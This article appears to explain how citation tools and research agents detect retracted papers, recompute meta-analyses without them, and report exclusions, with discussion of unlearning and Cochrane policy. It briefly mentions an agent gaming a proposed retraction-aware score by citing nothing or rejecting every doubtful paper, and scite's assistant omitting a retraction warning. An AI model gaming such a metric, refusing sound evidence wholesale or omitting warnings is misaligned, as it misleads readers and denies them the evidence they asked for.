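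Zotero flags retracted papers in the user's library and warns the user again when they try to cite one, according to Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration*. If a journal retracts a paper that is already cited in a document, Zotero warns the user the next time they update the citations, even if a co-author added it. The checks need a DOI or PubMed number, which limited them to about three quarters of Retraction Watch's data when Zotero introduced them in 2019. EndNote, a rival program, has similar warnings, according to Clarivate's *Retraction awareness*. Research agents rarely offer such warnings for finished reports, although a program could easily recheck a saved reference list every month.

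Zotero also protects users' privacy. It sends its server only a partial identifier that could belong to hundreds or thousands of publications, and finishes the match on the user's computer. An agent that handles confidential files could do the same.

The citation service scite adds retraction notices it detects itself to those from Crossref and PubMed. infoDOCKET's *scite introduces a new open system for the automated detection of retractions* (2022) reproduces the company's account of the system, which uses details such as titles to detect notices. But in Tay's 2025 test, scite's assistant left the retraction warning out of its summary. The assistant now labels references "verified" or "rejected". HKU's *Features and Limitations of Scite Assistant and Scite MCP* explains that these labels refer to relevance, but a reader could easily take "verified" to mean that somebody had checked the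 study.

Tay recommends that tools leave out retracted papers by default. If a user needs one, for example to study its history, he suggests using ordinary code to add the word "retracted" to the citation and giving the model the retraction notice for context. Adding the label in code is more reliable than asking the model to include a warning.

### Uploaded files and second-hand evidence

For an uploaded file, Tay proposes the same steps of finding the DOI, looking up the paper and warning the user if it has been retracted, even if the PDF doesn't say so. PaperQA2 already works from local files, so its retraction check should cover this case. An old scan without a DOI is harder to identify, and an agent that can't identify a file should tell the user it couldn't check it.

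The next check covers the papers that each source cites. If an agent reads 30 papers with 40 references each, it has 1,200 references to check, and another 48,000 if it also checks the references in those papers. Comparing them with a downloaded copy of the Retraction Watch database takes little computing. Deciding whether a paper depends on the retracted work or only mentions it is harder. In *Citation Context Analysis of Retracted Articles*, Ozturk, Bordignon and colleagues compare the reason for the retraction with the passage that cites the paper. If a journal retracted a paper for invented survival data, citing those data is a greater concern than citing the paper's definition of a disease.

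Checking a paper's references for retracted work can reveal a problem long before the publisher acts. In December 2023, the Feet of Clay Detector, which runs this check, flagged a Cochrane review of antioxidants for reduced fertility because it included four retracted papers. Cochrane added a warning to the review a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*. Journals have now retracted seven of the studies in the review and attached expressions of concern to two more.

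Cochrane has since checked all of its roughly 9,500 reviews and found retracted papers in the analyses of just under 1%. It didn't count retracted papers that reviews mentioned only as background or had already excluded. An agent could save a lot of reading by making the same distinction.

### Testing the numbers and recomputing the answer

Numerical tests come after the look-ups because they produce more false alarms. An agent should run each test only on data that meet the test's assumptions. A failed test is a reason to examine the study more closely and to check whether the agent's answer depends on it.

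Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart to determine the impact of a study/studies* sets out how review authors should do this for retracted studies, and an agent could follow much the same procedure:

1. Confirm that the review actually uses the retracted study.
2. Look for retractions, expressions of concern and editorial notes on the other studies, and assess all the retracted ones together.
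3. Work out how much of the data came from the retracted studies.
4. Repeat the meta-analysis without them, and see whether the estimate changes size or direction or falls outside the original confidence interval.
5. Reassess how certain the remaining evidence is.
6. Decide whether the conclusion still holds.

The guidance gives no cutoff for a meaningful change. It quotes one research team that used 15% of the data as its limit, and another that considered reviews most at risk above 30%. The fabricated trial in the earlier worked example had 20% of the weight, so it would exceed the first limit but not the second.

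That example also shows why an agent shouldn't rely on any single test in step 4. Removing the fake study changes the risk ratio from 0.81 (0.68–0.97) to 0.96 (0.79–1.17). The new ratio is still below 1 and just inside the original interval, but the apparent benefit has almost disappeared. If 10% of untreated patients die, about 53 people would need treatment to prevent one death at a ratio of 0.81, compared with 250 at 0.96.

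This makes a result that Cochrane also quotes less reassuring. Fanelli and colleagues found that removing the retracted study left the estimate within the original confidence interval in 96% of cases, but some of those estimates could still have changed enough to affect a treatment decision.

### One retracted trial, step by step

Suppose a user asks whether omega-3 supplements help people with COPD. The agent finds Matsuyama's falsified trial, the 2012 review by Giudetti and Cagnazzo, and the 2018 paper by Nordgren and colleagues. If the publisher still hasn't marked the trial's full text, the agent will find nothing wrong by reading it.

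A DOI look-up should return the 2008 retraction if the publisher or Retraction Watch has linked the notice to the trial. The same look-up would work for a PDF the user saved years ago. The agent then removes the trial from its evidence and records why.

The 2012 review has not been retracted, so the agent has to check its references to find Matsuyama's retracted trial. Because the review relies on that trial's results, the agent stops using the review as support for omega-3. Nordgren's claim depends on the review, so the agent has to drop that claim too, but it will do so only if it checks sources two steps back.

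The retraction is enough to exclude the trial, so numerical tests aren't needed here. If no trials remain when the agent recomputes its answer, it should report that it found no reliable trial evidence, which is different from finding that omega-3 doesn't work. It should also list the retracted trial, with the date and stated reason for the retraction, and name the two later papers whose claims depend on it.

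### Showing the reader what happened

A list of what the agent excluded lets the reader correct its mistakes. Jaradeh and Auer, in *Deep Research in the Era of Agentic AI*, want agents to record, for each statement, the search that found its source, the source's DOI or other stable identifier, and the reason for including it. They would also let a person veto any citation without such an identifier.

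*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging these records by four measures: how many claims have a link to evidence, whether the evidence supports them, whether the report reveals contradictions, and how much work a reader needs to check it. The last measure matters because a complete log of several hundred searches would be useless to most readers. One line for each excluded study is probably enough, giving its name, the reason for excluding it and the effect on the answer.

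### The retraction-aware score

Developers also need a way to measure whether these protections work. Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score:

*R* = 1 − (unexplained retracted citations / supporting citations)

The numerator is the number of retracted papers that a report uses as support without a warning. The denominator is the number of citations that support a claim, so an agent can't improve its score by adding irrelevant references. If a report has no supporting citations, the denominator is 1. A report with 40 supporting citations, 3 of them to retracted papers without a warning, scores 1 − 3/40, or 0.925.

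The score weights every supporting citation equally. If the three retracted papers are the only evidence that a drug works and the other 37 support background facts, the report still scores 0.925, although its conclusion has no valid support. If the report had 100 supporting citations, including the same three retracted papers, it would score 0.97.

Chauhan expects a system that cites broadly to score about 0.998 without special protection, because retractions are rare. If 0.2% of citations are retracted papers and they are spread at random, about 92% of reports with 40 citations will contain none (0.998⁴⁰) and score 1. Chauhan acknowledges that the score is therefore useful mainly for questions where retracted papers are common.

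An agent could also get a perfect score by citing nothing, or by rejecting every paper that looked slightly suspicious. A fair benchmark would need to include sound papers and count how many the agent wrongly rejected. It should also measure how much the answer changes when the retracted papers are removed, since the score is meant to prevent those papers from affecting the answer. Chauhan hasn't yet applied the score to a working agent.

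### Removing a claim from a trained model

Look-ups do not remove retracted claims that a model learned in training. Machine unlearning is further training meant to remove them. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) tested this on scientific claims, including 141 from 91 retracted papers in a public training collection.

Researchers wrote several questions about each claim and divided them into two sets. They trained the model to forget the answers to one set, then tested it on both. If the training had removed the claim itself, the model should also have failed the differently worded questions in the other set.

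One method, gradient difference, in essence minimises

*L* = average log *p*(answers to forget) − λ × average log *p*(answers to keep)

where *p* is the probability the model gives to an answer and λ sets how strongly the training protects other knowledge. A lower *L* makes the unwanted answers less likely and the others more likely. The table shows results for the retracted papers, using two small open models. "NPO" is negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to disfavour particular answers, and here it also included training on answers to keep.

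| Share of questions answered correctly | OLMo 3 7B, gradient difference | Llama 3 8B, NPO |
|---|---:|---:|
| Questions used for unlearning | 87.9% → 44.6% | 84.6% → 33.1% |
| Other questions on the same claims | 84.6% → 78.5% | 76.2% → 12.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU test) | 58.8% → 58.9% | 64.8% → 51.1% |

OLMo mostly lost the particular questions but kept the claims. Llama lost both, along with a good deal of general knowledge. When the researchers swapped the two sets for OLMo, forgetting spread further, and correct answers on the other set fell from 87.9% to 54.9%. But OLMo's score on findings from related papers, which it was supposed to keep, also fell, from 87.3% to 68.3%.

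Unlearning methods aren't ready to protect a research agent. Even if unlearning removed a claim from the model perfectly, the agent could find the same paper in a search and accept the claim again. A retracted paper can also contain true claims that other studies support. Until unlearning improves, it seems better to have the agent look up sources for its factual claims than to rely on what the model learned in training.

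Developers could at least disclose what they trained their models on. Chauhan wants publishers of AI-generated science to require a "corpus card", which would show whether the developer had removed retracted papers or only flagged them. Users could then better judge how much to trust answers that rely on a model's training, although the card wouldn't correct the model.

### Exclude, down-weight or flag?

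When an agent pools study results, the best default is to exclude retracted studies. Clarivate reports that its Web of Science Research Assistant leaves retracted papers out of its answers. That protects readers who want a quick summary, but someone who asks about a retracted paper by name needs to know it was retracted. Omitting the paper entirely could also hide a useful replacement, such as the revised report of the PREDIMED diet trial. An agent can avoid both problems by excluding the paper from its calculations but listing it in the report.

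When a study is only under suspicion, reporting the result both with and without it is more honest than down-weighting it. In the worked example, the risk ratio is 0.81 with the fabricated trial and 0.96 without it, so the reader can see how much depends on a single doubtful study. Halving the trial's weight gives 0.88 (0.73–1.05), which is hard to interpret and is wrong whether the trial is genuine or invented, since it should get either full weight or none.

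Flagging a study preserves the most information but relies on the reader to act on the flag. It suits minor problems that don't affect the answer, such as a misprinted p-value. If the study could reverse the conclusion, the main text should give the estimates with and without it, as well as a flag beside the citation.

### False accusations and long waits

Any check that goes beyond formal notices will sometimes flag honest researchers. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that difficult or misunderstood checks may have made their volunteers too sceptical. Most flags from a paper-mill screen can be wrong in fields where mill papers are rare. An agent should therefore describe the problem it found, such as "the reported mean is impossible for 28 whole-number answers", and never call a study fraudulent because of a flag.

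Rules based on journals or countries are even riskier, because they filter papers by origin. Jaradeh and Auer warn that agents can favour English-language research and high-impact journals, yet they also recommend lists of approved journals, such as those in the top quarter of their field. They cite evidence that one such filter removed 35% of irrelevant results without losing relevant ones, but that evidence does not show whether the filter removed dishonest papers. Such a list would exclude sound work in smaller regional journals and still admit suspected paper-mill articles from prestigious ones.

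A country's high rate of suspected fraud is a poor reason to discount a particular study. The journal *Anaesthesia* used authors' countries to decide who had to send raw data, which gave honest authors a chance to support their results. An agent that quietly gave less weight to Chinese or Egyptian trials would deny honest authors that chance. Nobody seems to have measured how much sound research such rules would discard, so developers should check how often a rule wrongly flags studies from each country and journal before using it.

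Waiting for a formal retraction also harms people. Cochrane's *When beauty is but skin deep* (2021) cites research on retracted papers in obstetrics and gynaecology, where the median time to retraction was two years and the longest was 18. For example, Cochrane kept Fujii's trials in the main analysis of Carlisle's review because they had not been retracted.

### Who should decide?

Cochrane's policy no longer requires reviewers to wait. According to slides published by the National Academies, reviewers should leave out retracted studies, and also problematic ones unless somebody resolves the problems.

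| Situation | What Cochrane does |
|---|---|
| A journal retracted the study before the review came out | Lists it as excluded |
| A journal retracts the study after the review comes out | Adds a warning, assesses the effect, then updates or retracts the review if necessary |
| The study has an expression of concern | Authors can move it to "awaiting classification" |
| The study looks untrustworthy but has no notice | Authors assess it with a tool such as INSPECT-SR and alert the journal |

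When Cochrane assesses how a retracted study affects a review, it ignores the reason for the retraction, because publishers may leave reasons out of their notices, for instance on legal grounds. This is a sensible rule for an agent too, since it avoids guessing at motives. Cochrane couldn't agree on when to retract a review. Some of the people it consulted thought 15% of the data coming from a retracted study was enough, others wanted more than 50%, and some thought retracting a review for this reason would rarely be appropriate.

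The "awaiting classification" category would be particularly useful for agents because it lets them set a study aside without declaring it false. *Identifying and managing problematic trials* describes a Cochrane review that used this category for studies with open questions and excluded those with serious problems. Two authors made each decision independently. The screening removed more than 40% of the studies in the review's first update, which shows how much such checks can affect a conclusion.

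Publishers, integrity researchers and Cochrane all leave the final judgement to people, but the judgements differ. Journal editors decide whether to retract a paper, and institutions investigate misconduct. Review authors decide whether a study is trustworthy enough to use, which doesn't require proof of misconduct. When a retraction affects a published Cochrane review, its authors assess how much and an editor decides what to do. Jodi Schneider told Retraction Watch that Cochrane should publish the outcome even if the retracted study made little difference, so readers know someone has checked.

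An agent can safely exclude retracted studies without asking, because the rule for them is settled. If a study looks suspicious but has no retraction notice, the agent should give the user the estimates with and without it, along with the evidence for its concern. The user can then decide which estimate to rely on and report the problem to the journal, as Cochrane advises its authors to do.
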